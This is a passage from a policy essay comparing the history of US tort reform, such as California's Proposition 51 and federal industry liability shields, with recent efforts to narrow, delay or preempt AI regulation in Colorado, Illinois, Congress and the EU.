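The narrowest limits on liability were almost impossible to oppose. In 1999, for example, the Pew Charitable Trusts described a West Virginia law that limited the liability of doctors who volunteer at school sports events.

Efforts to extend damages caps from doctors to all defendants often failed, though. California never extended its cap to all injury cases, and many other states' caps also cover only medical malpractice. Starting with a sympathetic defendant gets a principle into law, but extending it to the next group still takes enough votes. If the AI industry copied this approach, it would probably seek protection first for clinics that use AI to read scans, and only later for companion chatbots.

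### Model bills

State legislators often have few staff, so a finished bill is useful to them. The American Legislative Exchange Council had model bills on most of the coalition's aims, including two on punitive damages and expert witnesses. In January 2011, less than a month after Republicans took control of the state government, Wisconsin capped punitive damages at $200,000 or twice the compensation, whichever is greater, and told judges to screen expert testimony more strictly. The new majority could move so quickly partly because others had already worked out what such a law should say.

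Similar laws still appear in several states at once. Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Kansas, Montana and Oklahoma regulated outside investment in lawsuits in 2025, and North Dakota and Georgia passed laws making it harder to sue over pesticide warnings, according to *2025 Civil Justice Update*, a review for defence lawyers (Behrens, 2026). The timing alone doesn't prove that the states worked from a shared draft, because legislators also copy their neighbours.

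### Proposition 51

In about half the states, a group that can't get a bill through the legislature can collect signatures and put it to the voters. California's Senate had passed bills limiting joint and several liability in three successive two-year sessions, but the Assembly passed none of them. Most bills like these died in the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, whose members Brown appointed. Supporters of the Senate bills then based a ballot measure on them (Arguelles 1988, *Evangelatos v. Superior Court*). Voters approved the measure, Proposition 51, by 62.1 to 37.9 percent in June 1986.

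Proposition 51 was a compromise that kept joint and several liability for economic damages but made each defendant pay only its own share of noneconomic damages. Suppose an uninsured driver with no money goes through a stop sign hidden by a branch and hits another car. The other driver suffers $400,000 in economic damages and $600,000 in noneconomic damages. A jury finds the uninsured driver 95 percent at fault and the city 5 percent for not trimming the tree.

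| Rule | City's economic damages | City's noneconomic damages | City pays in total | Victim goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Liability by share of fault | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 |
| Proposition 51 | $400,000 | $30,000 | $430,000 | $570,000 |

Under the old rule, the city could sue the uninsured driver for his $950,000 share, but he couldn't pay it. Other states set different limits. In South Dakota, a defendant that is less than half at fault owes at most twice its share, so the city would pay $100,000.

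Like a damages cap, Proposition 51 costs victims most when they have little income to lose. If the victim were a child with $100,000 in economic damages and $900,000 in noneconomic damages, the total loss would still be $1 million, but the city would pay only $145,000.

Cities campaigned for the change because they were often the only defendant with money. A city looks after the roads, signs and traffic lights at most crash sites, so an injured person's lawyer can often find something to blame it for. It also can't move away, and it can raise taxes to pay an award. In 1986 many Californian cities had no liability insurance, so a large award could come out of the budget for police or parks. The counties' association was one of the main sponsors of Proposition 51, and all 58 counties supported it. The counties could tell voters that taxpayers were paying for crashes caused by drunk drivers,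 which was true in some cases.

The savings were probably smaller than the campaign implied. Supporters said the old rule cost tens of millions of dollars a year, apparently counting businesses as well as public bodies. The official summary of the measure, *Multiple Defendants Tort Damage Liability* (1986), estimated that state and local governments could together save "several millions of dollars" in any one year. Supporters also admitted that passing it would not guarantee anyone affordable insurance.

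Voters heard little of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Deep Pockets* (1986) endorsed the measure but complained that both sides had spent millions on television ads full of "horror stories" that often had little to do with it. Trial lawyers paid for most of the opposition campaign.

Proposition 51 also changed the bargaining in the legislature. Before the vote, Brown had said the result would not sway him. In September 1987 he helped broker a deal among doctors, insurers, manufacturers and trial lawyers, which they sketched on a napkin in a Sacramento restaurant. Serna (2025), in *Joint and several liability needs our protection*, calls this "Napkin Deal" a huge compromise. The deal made punitive damages harder to win and protected tobacco companies from many lawsuits. Voters had considered neither change in 1986. In return, the trial lawyers got somewhat looser limits on their fees in malpractice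 cases and a promise of peace for several years.

### Contesting judicial elections

Even after a tort reform law passed, the state's highest court could strike it down. Many states elect these judges, so business groups and trial lawyers both had reason to spend on the elections. In 2004 business groups backed Lloyd Karmeier for a seat on the Illinois Supreme Court, and trial lawyers backed Gordon Maag. The candidates raised about $9.3 million between them, a record for a state court race at the time. Karmeier won, but this changed only one vote, and Democrats kept their majority on the court.

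Reformers sometimes got more for their money in legislative elections. In 1996, Texas reformers helped pay for a campaign to unseat Democrats in the state House. The Texas Observer's *Civil Justice for Sale* (1997) calls it the most expensive legislative campaign the state had seen. The magazine opposed tort reform, and its editorial quotes a new Democratic member who feared the donors would "buy this House."

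Judicial elections could matter for AI as well, because state courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. The two main AI election networks have focused on legislators so far, but a company facing hundreds of lawsuits in one state might gain more by spending on that state's supreme court elections.

### Why general reform failed in Congress

These tactics worked much less well in Washington. Cancelled policies put pressure mainly on state legislators, who could change the rules that insurers complained about. Once most states had acted and insurance was easier to buy, Congress faced no comparable deadline. Trial lawyers could also concentrate on defeating a single national bill, and the Senate's rules let 41 senators block it.

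The best argument for a federal law was that a manufacturer selling in 50 states had to follow 50 sets of liability rules. The obvious reply was that tort law had always belonged to the states. This was awkward for conservatives who wanted fewer lawsuits but also wanted Washington to leave the states alone.

Congress came closest to enacting a national product liability law in 1996, after Republicans had won both chambers. It passed a bill that would have limited punitive damages, usually to $250,000 or twice the compensation, whichever was greater. The bill would also have ended joint and several liability for noneconomic damages, as Proposition 51 had in California, and barred many suits over workplace equipment more than 15 years old. President Bill Clinton vetoed it on 2 May, objecting that it would intrude on the states' authority and displace state laws mainly where those laws favoured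 consumers. The House voted 258 to 163 to override the veto, short of the two-thirds it needed.

After the veto, reformers turned back to the states. A spokesman for Texans for Lawsuit Reform told Pew in 1999 that the federal effort had "run aground on the rocks of partisanship." Florida, Alabama and Texas passed further limits on lawsuits that year. Also that year, an Alabama jury awarded $581 million to a family that said it had been overcharged $1,200 for two satellite dishes. Some states also protected businesses from suits over the Y2K bug, a date error that people expected to disrupt computers on 1 January 2000. Those states limited liability for a technology's failures before anyone knew how much harm the failures would do, as an early liability shield for AI would.

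### Protection for single industries

Congress was much more willing to help one industry at a time. Clinton had signed a law protecting makers of small aircraft less than two years before he vetoed the general bill.

| Law | The problem put to Congress | What the industry gained | What injured people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | Lawsuits were driving manufacturers out, and whooping cough vaccine was running short | Claims go first to a no-fault programme, and later suits face strict limits | Payment from a fund financed by a tax on each dose |
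| General Aviation Revitalization Act (1994) | Production had fallen from about 18,000 planes a year in the late 1970s to about 1,000 | Protection from most suits over older small planes | Suits over newer planes and recently replaced parts |
| Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) | Dozens of cities and counties were suing over gun violence | Protection from most suits over crimes committed with their guns | Suits over defective guns and some illegal sales |

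Each law was narrow enough for members of Congress to see whom it would help. Trial lawyers opposed such bills, but each threatened only a small part of their income, so they had less reason to fight it as hard as they fought a general bill. The laws also left injured people with some remedy, though the gun law left shooting victims with very little.

Vaccine and aircraft makers had another advantage because lawsuits appeared to be driving useful products off the market. Parents needed the vaccines, and aircraft factories employed people in particular districts. Cessna had stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and promised to resume if Congress limited its liability, which Congress did. Members could therefore point to something their constituents would get in return for limiting liability.

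Gun makers couldn't point to a shortage, since guns were easy to buy in 2005, but they had millions of customers who cared about the issue and voted on it. The role of cities had also changed. In 1986 cities campaigned for Proposition 51 to reduce their liability because people were suing them, but by the late 1990s some cities were suing gun makers.

AI companies don't have either advantage yet. They are releasing new products, not withdrawing them because of lawsuits, and their users haven't organised to protect the companies. An AI tool that hospitals relied on could become the equivalent of the vaccine if its maker threatened to withdraw it. The 1986 law would then be a fairer model than the gun law because it limited injured people's right to sue but also created a fund for them.

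### Florida, Georgia and the laws of the 2020s

Florida passed the first big package of the new wave. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed it in February 2023 and signed it on 24 March, the day it reached his desk. It took effect immediately, according to Jacksonville Today's *DeSantis signs reforms limiting lawsuits against businesses* (2023). DeSantis said Florida had been "a judicial hellhole for far too long", borrowing the American Tort Reform Association's phrase.

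The law, HB 837, cut the time limit for most negligence suits from four years to two. It also made it harder to sue insurers over how they handle claims, changed the evidence juries hear about medical bills, and gave property owners more protection (Office of Governor Ron DeSantis, *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Comprehensive Legal Reforms into Law*, 2023). The most important change for AI cases may be to the comparative fault rule. A plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant can now generally recover nothing in a negligence case. If a Florida jury put most of the blame for a suicide on the person who died, the family could lose the whole award, whereas the old rule would only have reduced it.

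In April 2025, Georgia Governor Brian Kemp signed a package that limits when businesses are liable for crimes on their premises, lets either side ask for a separate trial on damages, and allows jurors to hear whether a crash victim wore a seatbelt. According to Kemp's office, it also stops plaintiffs' lawyers from suggesting a figure for pain by comparing it with an athlete's salary or the price of a fighter jet. The package doesn't cap damages, but a rule like this could lower awards without setting a limit that voters would notice.

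Legal Newsline's *Georgia passes wide-ranging tort-reform package to address controversial court system* (2025) reports that a tort reform law had been the state Chamber of Commerce's top priority for 20 years. The House passed the package 91 to 82, with the minimum number of votes needed. The Chamber had no sudden insurance collapse to press lawmakers to act quickly, but it could wait for a governor who wanted the law enough to use his influence to pass it.

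Georgia's Governor Kemp made the familiar argument that the law would help stabilise insurance costs, and used Waffle House, a restaurant chain Georgians love, to explain why businesses needed help. Kramon (2025), in *Georgia Gov. Kemp signs 2 laws aimed at cutting jury awards*, reports that verdicts above $10 million make up less than 1 percent of outcomes. Kramon also cites a newspaper investigation that uncovered a report finding that Florida's insurers had hidden profits while claiming to lose money. Opponents said rates in Florida hadn't fallen two years after its law passed, while supporters said rates had stabilised and needed more time.

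Georgia's legislators went further in 2026 with laws that include new protection for companies against shareholder suits (Manins, 2026, *Georgia lawmakers give businesses a boost in court battles*). The 2025 package suffered a setback in an appeals court that September.

States moved in different directions. Montana voted in 2025 to double its cap on noneconomic damages in malpractice cases by the end of the decade. But Behrens also reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York vetoed, for the fourth time, a bill to increase what families can recover for a wrongful death. The veto came in December 2025, the same month she signed the RAISE Act. A New York family whose child died because of an AI system would therefore still find it hard to win compensation for their grief.

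In California, public bodies are again asking for protection. City and county attorneys have suggested capping damages in cases against governments, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Navigating the way forward while keeping our values*. The consulting firm BRG's *Estimated Cost Savings to the State of California and Its Municipalities* (2026) argues that the state and its municipalities pay too much in car accident claims, partly because people think they have "deep pockets." The study is labelled an "Uber Report", and Uber has an interest in cheaper car accident claims.

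## How AI rules are being narrowed, delayed or overridden

Tort reformers went to state legislatures to cut back liability that courts had expanded. State legislatures wrote many of the AI rules, so companies that dislike those rules have more reason to turn to Congress, which could override all of them with a single act but hasn't done so. The clearest American rollback so far was in Colorado, where legislators replaced their own law before it took effect.

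### Colorado's first AI act

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about someone's job, education, loan, home, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It put duties on the developers of these systems and on deployers, such as a bank that bought software to score mortgage applicants.

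The main duty was to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. This resembled negligence, except that only the attorney general could enforce it. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and, at least once a year, assess each system's impact and check that it wasn't discriminating. A deployer that did all this was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments.

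The act covered far more organisations than the frontier safety laws do, because any sizeable employer, lender, landlord or college in Colorado could be a deployer. It could therefore unite ordinary businesses and technology companies in opposition, much as joint and several liability once united towns and engineers with large manufacturers.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act but expressed reservations, and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. In a special session that August, legislators could agree only on a postponement, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The start date moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

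### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later, the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection in two ways. It required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which the department said forced them to discriminate. It also exempted uses of AI that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

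The act does contain the exemption that the second argument challenges, but the first argument depends on how a company would comply. A lender could reduce a racial gap by giving some applicants extra points for their race, which would raise the constitutional problem. It could also reduce the gap by dropping a question that doesn't help predict repayment, which probably wouldn't raise that problem.

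No judge has ruled on either argument. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the deal on 27 April. The court had not found that xAI was likely to win, though LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) calls the pause an injunction.

The court order favours companies more than a simple pause would. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI until 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules to ask for an injunction. It bars Weiser from investigating or penalising any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on that request, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) confirms. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative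 session.

If the state adopted its final rules on 20 December, xAI would have until 17 January to file. If the court then ruled on 1 April, every violation up to 15 April would go unpunished. Unless the court changes its order, Colorado's new law will therefore start to bind companies on 1 January 2027, before anyone can enforce it.

The lawsuit probably didn't cause the rewrite. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft bill to repeal and re-enact the same part of Colorado's statutes, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), is dated March, a month before xAI sued. The suit may still have helped the bill pass, since if legislators had done nothing, their attorney general would have had to defend the old act against the federal government.

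### The replacement, duty by duty

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the bill. Robert Rodriguez, the state Senate's Democratic majority leader, sponsored both acts. The table compares the 2024 text with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

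| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers take reasonable care | No new duty, but older discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | Deployers run a programme, assess impacts and check for discrimination every year | None |
| Information for deployers | Intended uses, training data, limitations, and how the developer tested for discrimination | Intended uses, categories of training data, limitations, and instructions for human review |
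| Public statements | Both summarise their systems and how they manage the risks | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | The system's role within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
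| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required unless it is obvious | Not in this act |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix it themselves and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
| Dividing liability | Not addressed | By share of fault in discrimination suits |

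The biggest loss is the duty of care and the assessments that went with it. The 2024 act required a bank to look for bias before anyone complained. Under the 2026 act, the bank tells a rejected applicant that software played a part, and the applicant has to work out whether the result was unfair. That is hard to do from a single case, because bias usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants.

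The first act already barred private suits under its terms, so leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone was not a concession to industry in 2026. Both acts also preserved claims under existing laws. Under the new act, compliance is no defence to a suit under discrimination, consumer protection or product liability law. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination, and a notice that software influenced the decision may help her lawyer begin building a case.

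A company used to have to find a problem itself to earn a defence. Now the attorney general must usually warn it first and give it 60 days to fix the violation, so a company can ignore the law until it gets a warning. The attorney general can skip the warning if the violation was knowing or repeated, or if it can't be fixed. The provision expires at the start of 2030, and from 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many companies got the chance to fix a violation and how many failed to do so.

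The legislature also gave the attorney general's department just $46,190 for the work in the 2026-27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. The act covers only half of that year, but one part-time official is still very little for a law that applies to most large employers and lenders in a state, especially when nobody else can enforce it.

The rule on shares of fault comes from tort reform. If a court finds an employer 60 percent at fault for using a biased screening tool and the tool's bankrupt developer 40 percent, the rejected applicant may collect only the employer's 60 percent. This part of the act is headed "no joint and several liability", though the text permits it where existing law does. Colorado had already restricted joint and several liability for ordinary accidents in the 1980s.

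A developer is also liable in these discrimination suits only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. In return, the act protects deployers from one-sided contracts by voiding terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. This part of the act looks like a settlement between developers and deployers, and the injured person bears the risk that one of them can't pay.

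### Retreat or refinement

EPIC stresses that the new act repealed significant parts of the old one and delayed the rest. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes the opposite view, relying on an analysis by the law firm Mintz. It points out that the new act covers a wider range of technology and that a company can't avoid the act merely by keeping a human reviewer in the process.

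The first of these points is right. The old act covered AI systems that infer how to produce their outputs, while the new one covers almost any software that processes personal data to help make a decision, so even a simple scoring formula can count. But judging by the texts, the new test for how much the software must matter, "materially influence", seems narrower than the old "substantial factor", although PYMNTS says it is broader. An output used to count if it assisted in the decision and was capable of changing the outcome, whereas now it must actually affect the outcome.

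Polis also signed three other AI laws in 2026, covering conversational AI services, AI in health insurance decisions and AI in psychotherapy, according to the National Law Review. The legislature therefore does not seem to have abandoned AI regulation altogether, but none of these laws restores the duty to look for discrimination in hiring or lending.

The new act retreats from the duties that were supposed to prevent harm, but its changes to the notices and the right to human review are closer to refinements. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the act narrower than its predecessor but still significant for the companies it covers, which seems fair. He also notes that the 2024 act never took effect. Legislators therefore weakened the law based on predictions, without knowing whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost.

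### The Chamber of Commerce's requests

The new act leaves many details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) took comments from 11 August to 26 October. On the last day, groups representing technology, banking and other industries asked for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They included the US Chamber of Commerce, which had spent two decades lobbying for tort reform.

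Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the attorney general to:

- start the rules' obligations at least twelve months after publishing them, or else provide a grace period or phase them in;
- write a promise of lenient enforcement into the rules, with notice and a chance to fix violations, if a delay isn't legally possible;
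- drop a presumption that software influenced a decision whenever the two agree;
- let companies name only the categories of their data sources, such as "public records", and withhold the scores their software produces;
- publish an estimate of what the rules will cost businesses.

Some of this is reasonable. A loan officer who rejects an application after reading it carefully wasn't necessarily swayed by software that recommended the same. But the draft lets the company rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, any company could claim that its staff independently agreed with the software every time, and a rejected applicant couldn't check.

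The request for a twelve-month grace period is harder to justify, since Colorado has postponed these duties twice and the attorney general had already said he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Companies do have a problem if the final rules appear only days before they apply, but a shorter grace period would solve it. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked the attorney general for stronger rules in the same proceeding.

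### Illinois and the shield for catastrophic harm

Colorado's legislators cut back a statute, but an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have cut back tort law itself by limiting when people could sue the developers of the most advanced AI models over a disaster. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The disasters it covered were the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or someone's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports.

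The word "recklessly" matters most here. If a developer carelessly skipped a standard test and its model then helped someone release a toxin that killed 200 people, the families could ordinarily sue for negligence. Under SB 3444, they would have to prove that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it, or something close to that. The thresholds would also produce strange results. If a developer's carelessness led its model to cause an industrial accident that injured 99 people, all of them could sue for negligence, but one more injury would trigger the shield and block all of their negligence claims.

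OpenAI backed the bill. A spokesperson said it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Another OpenAI representative told legislators that the country needed a federal framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. The bill would have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping rules.

The best argument for a shield like this is that lawsuits do little to prevent catastrophes, because a disaster that kills thousands could cost more than the developer owns. Requiring developers to publish safety reports might do more good. But a developer could publish a vague report and still qualify for the shield, and the bill as Tolomia describes it offered victims nothing in place of the lawsuits they would lose. By contrast, Congress created a compensation fund when it limited suits over vaccines in 1986.

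SB 3444, which would have given developers protection in return for reports, remained a proposal. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different bill, a frontier safety law that imposes duties on developers, including annual audits, without that protection.

### The ten-year moratorium

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a maximum that they may not (a ceiling). The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws would have overridden them without setting either kind of standard. In 2025 House Republicans added to a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so supporters would have avoided the 60-vote requirement that usually stops such measures.

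The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* reproduces one version of the ban's text and criticizes it, arguing that the ban would have blocked lawsuits as well as regulations because the Supreme Court has held that "regulating" can include liability under state common law. The paper gives the example of Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, which the ban would have stopped on that reading.

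The text had an exception for general laws that treat AI like other systems with "comparable functions". The paper argues that AI mostly replaces people, so there is often no comparable system. This answers a claim supporters could make, that the exception saves negligence law because negligence law applies to lathes and chatbots alike. The text also joins its four conditions for an exception with "and", a point the paper does not make. Read literally, the text would save a state law only if the law met all four conditions, including that its main purpose is to clear legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it. A court might have read the text less strictly, but it would have taken injured people years to find out.

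The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise on a shorter moratorium had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had led the effort in the Senate, voted for removal. But the moratorium needed only a bare majority, and its supporters couldn't get one. Forty state attorneys general had signed a letter against it, and many Republicans didn't want the federal government to stop their own states from protecting children online. Concern for state authority was also one of President Clinton's reasons for vetoing the national product liability bill in 1996.

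### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the challenges, and in March 2026 the White House released a framework for federal legislation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

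A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. Proskauer believes the Colorado case was the government's first attempt to do this under the order. Colorado's legislature replaced the act before a judge could rule, so the case led to a pause in enforcement but set no precedent.

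The equal protection argument would also be of little use against the frontier safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they concern catastrophes and don't require companies to compare outcomes by race or sex. To challenge them in court, the government would need a different argument, such as that a state is regulating commerce outside its borders or compelling companies to speak.

### The drafts of 2026

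Later proposals offered a federal standard in exchange for preemption of state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

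Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Companies would still have had those laws' main duties, but states would have lost the power to require more. The draft used the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, and state attorneys general could still have enforced it. Penalties would have reached $1 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

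Brad Carson, who also runs the nonprofit arm of Public First, objected that the draft would turn existing minimum standards into maximum ones just as the technology was changing fastest. Others said it would block more state laws than its text indicated. Rules about developing a model are hard to separate from rules about using it. For example, a rule that a chatbot must respond safely when users talk about suicide appears to concern use, but the company may have to retrain the model to comply.

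In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a stronger bill but had not published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the bill based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. Developers would owe a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

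The duty of care resembles one that California included in SB 1047 but left out of SB 53. New York also dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases. A federal law that restored such a duty while overriding the state laws could protect the public better than current law does. It could also leave the public with less protection than the state laws provide, if Congress later weakened the duty and the states could no longer make up for it.

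On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own AI safety bill, which safety advocates called weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The episode is awkward for Anthropic, which pays for much of the campaign to defend AI rules, and it suggests that developers on both sides of that campaign would accept preemption if they liked the federal standard.

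### Bills that go the other way

Trahan's next proposal, the draft CLAIM Act, would expand liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties, such as the identity theft victims in Gabriel Weil's example, to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. There were few similar proposals during tort reform. While Congress was considering limits on product liability in the 1990s, no comparable federal bill to expand it was close to the centre of the debate.

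By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
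- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

Six months earlier, Trahan had offered to suspend state laws for three years. Carson's other organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging her not to. Nobody outside her office knows whether the advertisements, the election or new evidence about AI changed her position, but federal preemption was harder for a Democrat to support in December than in June.

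### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed will lapse, and a Democratic majority is unlikely to revive a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them. The incoming House includes Manny Rutinel, who sponsored both Colorado's 2024 AI act and its replacement.

Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and unless many Republicans broke with him, Congress would probably fail to override the veto, as it did with Clinton in 1996. Any federal law in the next two years will therefore need support from both parties. The obvious bargain would give companies a single national standard and give Democrats stricter duties on those companies, which is roughly what the Senate negotiators were discussing in September. The election makes a law that only overrides state rules much less likely, but Congress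 could still pass one that sets serious federal duties and bars states from going further.

The Justice Department can sue states without Congress's permission, so if legislation stalls, the task force may become the administration's main way of challenging state AI laws. The Colorado case shows that even an undecided lawsuit can stop enforcement for months.

### Withdrawal and delay in the European Union

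The EU has also weakened its rules, though without a dispute over federalism. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the revised Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing for negligence by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

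The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and gives claimants similar help with evidence. But it usually doesn't cover the losses of someone denied a job offer by a biased hiring system, so the withdrawal leaves that person to rely on ordinary national law and prove what went wrong inside the software.

The larger change is to the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027, and delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have started.

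Supporters of the delay pointed out that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, from December. As in Colorado, legislators passed narrow rules against obvious abuses while delaying broad duties for ordinary businesses.

Colorado and the EU both delayed similar rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending and other such decisions, which impose duties on thousands of banks and employers. SB 53, whose main duties fall on a few rich developers, took effect on time. This is some evidence that a rule's survival depends more on how many ordinary organisations it burdens than on how much AI companies dislike it, though three cases are too few to settle this.

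### Which forms of rollback have worked

| Case | Form of rollback | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's postponement (2025) | Delay | Took effect |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Replacement, with narrower duties and a further delay | Law, starting 1 January 2027 |
| The agreed pause in the xAI case | Non-enforcement | In force, and covers the new act |
| The Chamber's requests in Colorado | Delay and narrowing | Awaiting final rules |
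| Illinois SB 3444 | Narrowing of tort law through a liability shield | Not enacted |
| Ten-year moratorium | Preemption with no federal standard | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365 | An attempt at preemption through the courts | In force, with no court victory in the Colorado case |
| House draft of June 2026 | Preemption, with federal replacements for the frontier laws | Not enacted |
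| Senate draft of September 2026 | Preemption, with a federal duty of care | Not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | Preemption of some state laws | The company is rewriting it |
| EU AI Liability Directive | None in the strict sense, because it never became law | Withdrawn |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | Delay | Took effect in July 2026 |

Preemption has attracted the most attention but has so far changed no state law. Delay has worked in both Colorado and the European Union. A legislator can vote for a delay while claiming to support the rule, and companies can use the extra time to argue for a weaker one. Colorado's first postponement lasted less than five months, and by the end of it the legislature had repealed the postponed duties.

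## How long tort reforms lasted, and what makes laws hold

Colorado replaced its AI duties before they applied to any company. Most tort reforms lasted far longer. *How Tort Reform Affects Insurance Markets* (Grace and Leverty, 2010) found that courts or legislatures had undone 40 of the 148 reforms that states enacted from 1985 to 2005.

### Which tort reforms fell

Grace and Leverty, who study insurance, wanted to know whether insurers could count on a new law to last. They started with the American Tort Reform Association's list of tort reforms. They checked it against a legal scholar's database and with the trial lawyers' national association, because the list sometimes omits laws that courts overturned.

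| Type of reform | Number undone by 2005 | Share of those enacted | Average estimated risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on noneconomic damages | 14 | 35 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Changes to the collateral source rule | 9 | 32 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Limits on punitive damages | 7 | 27 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Limits on joint and several liability | 10 | 18 percent | 1.5 percent |

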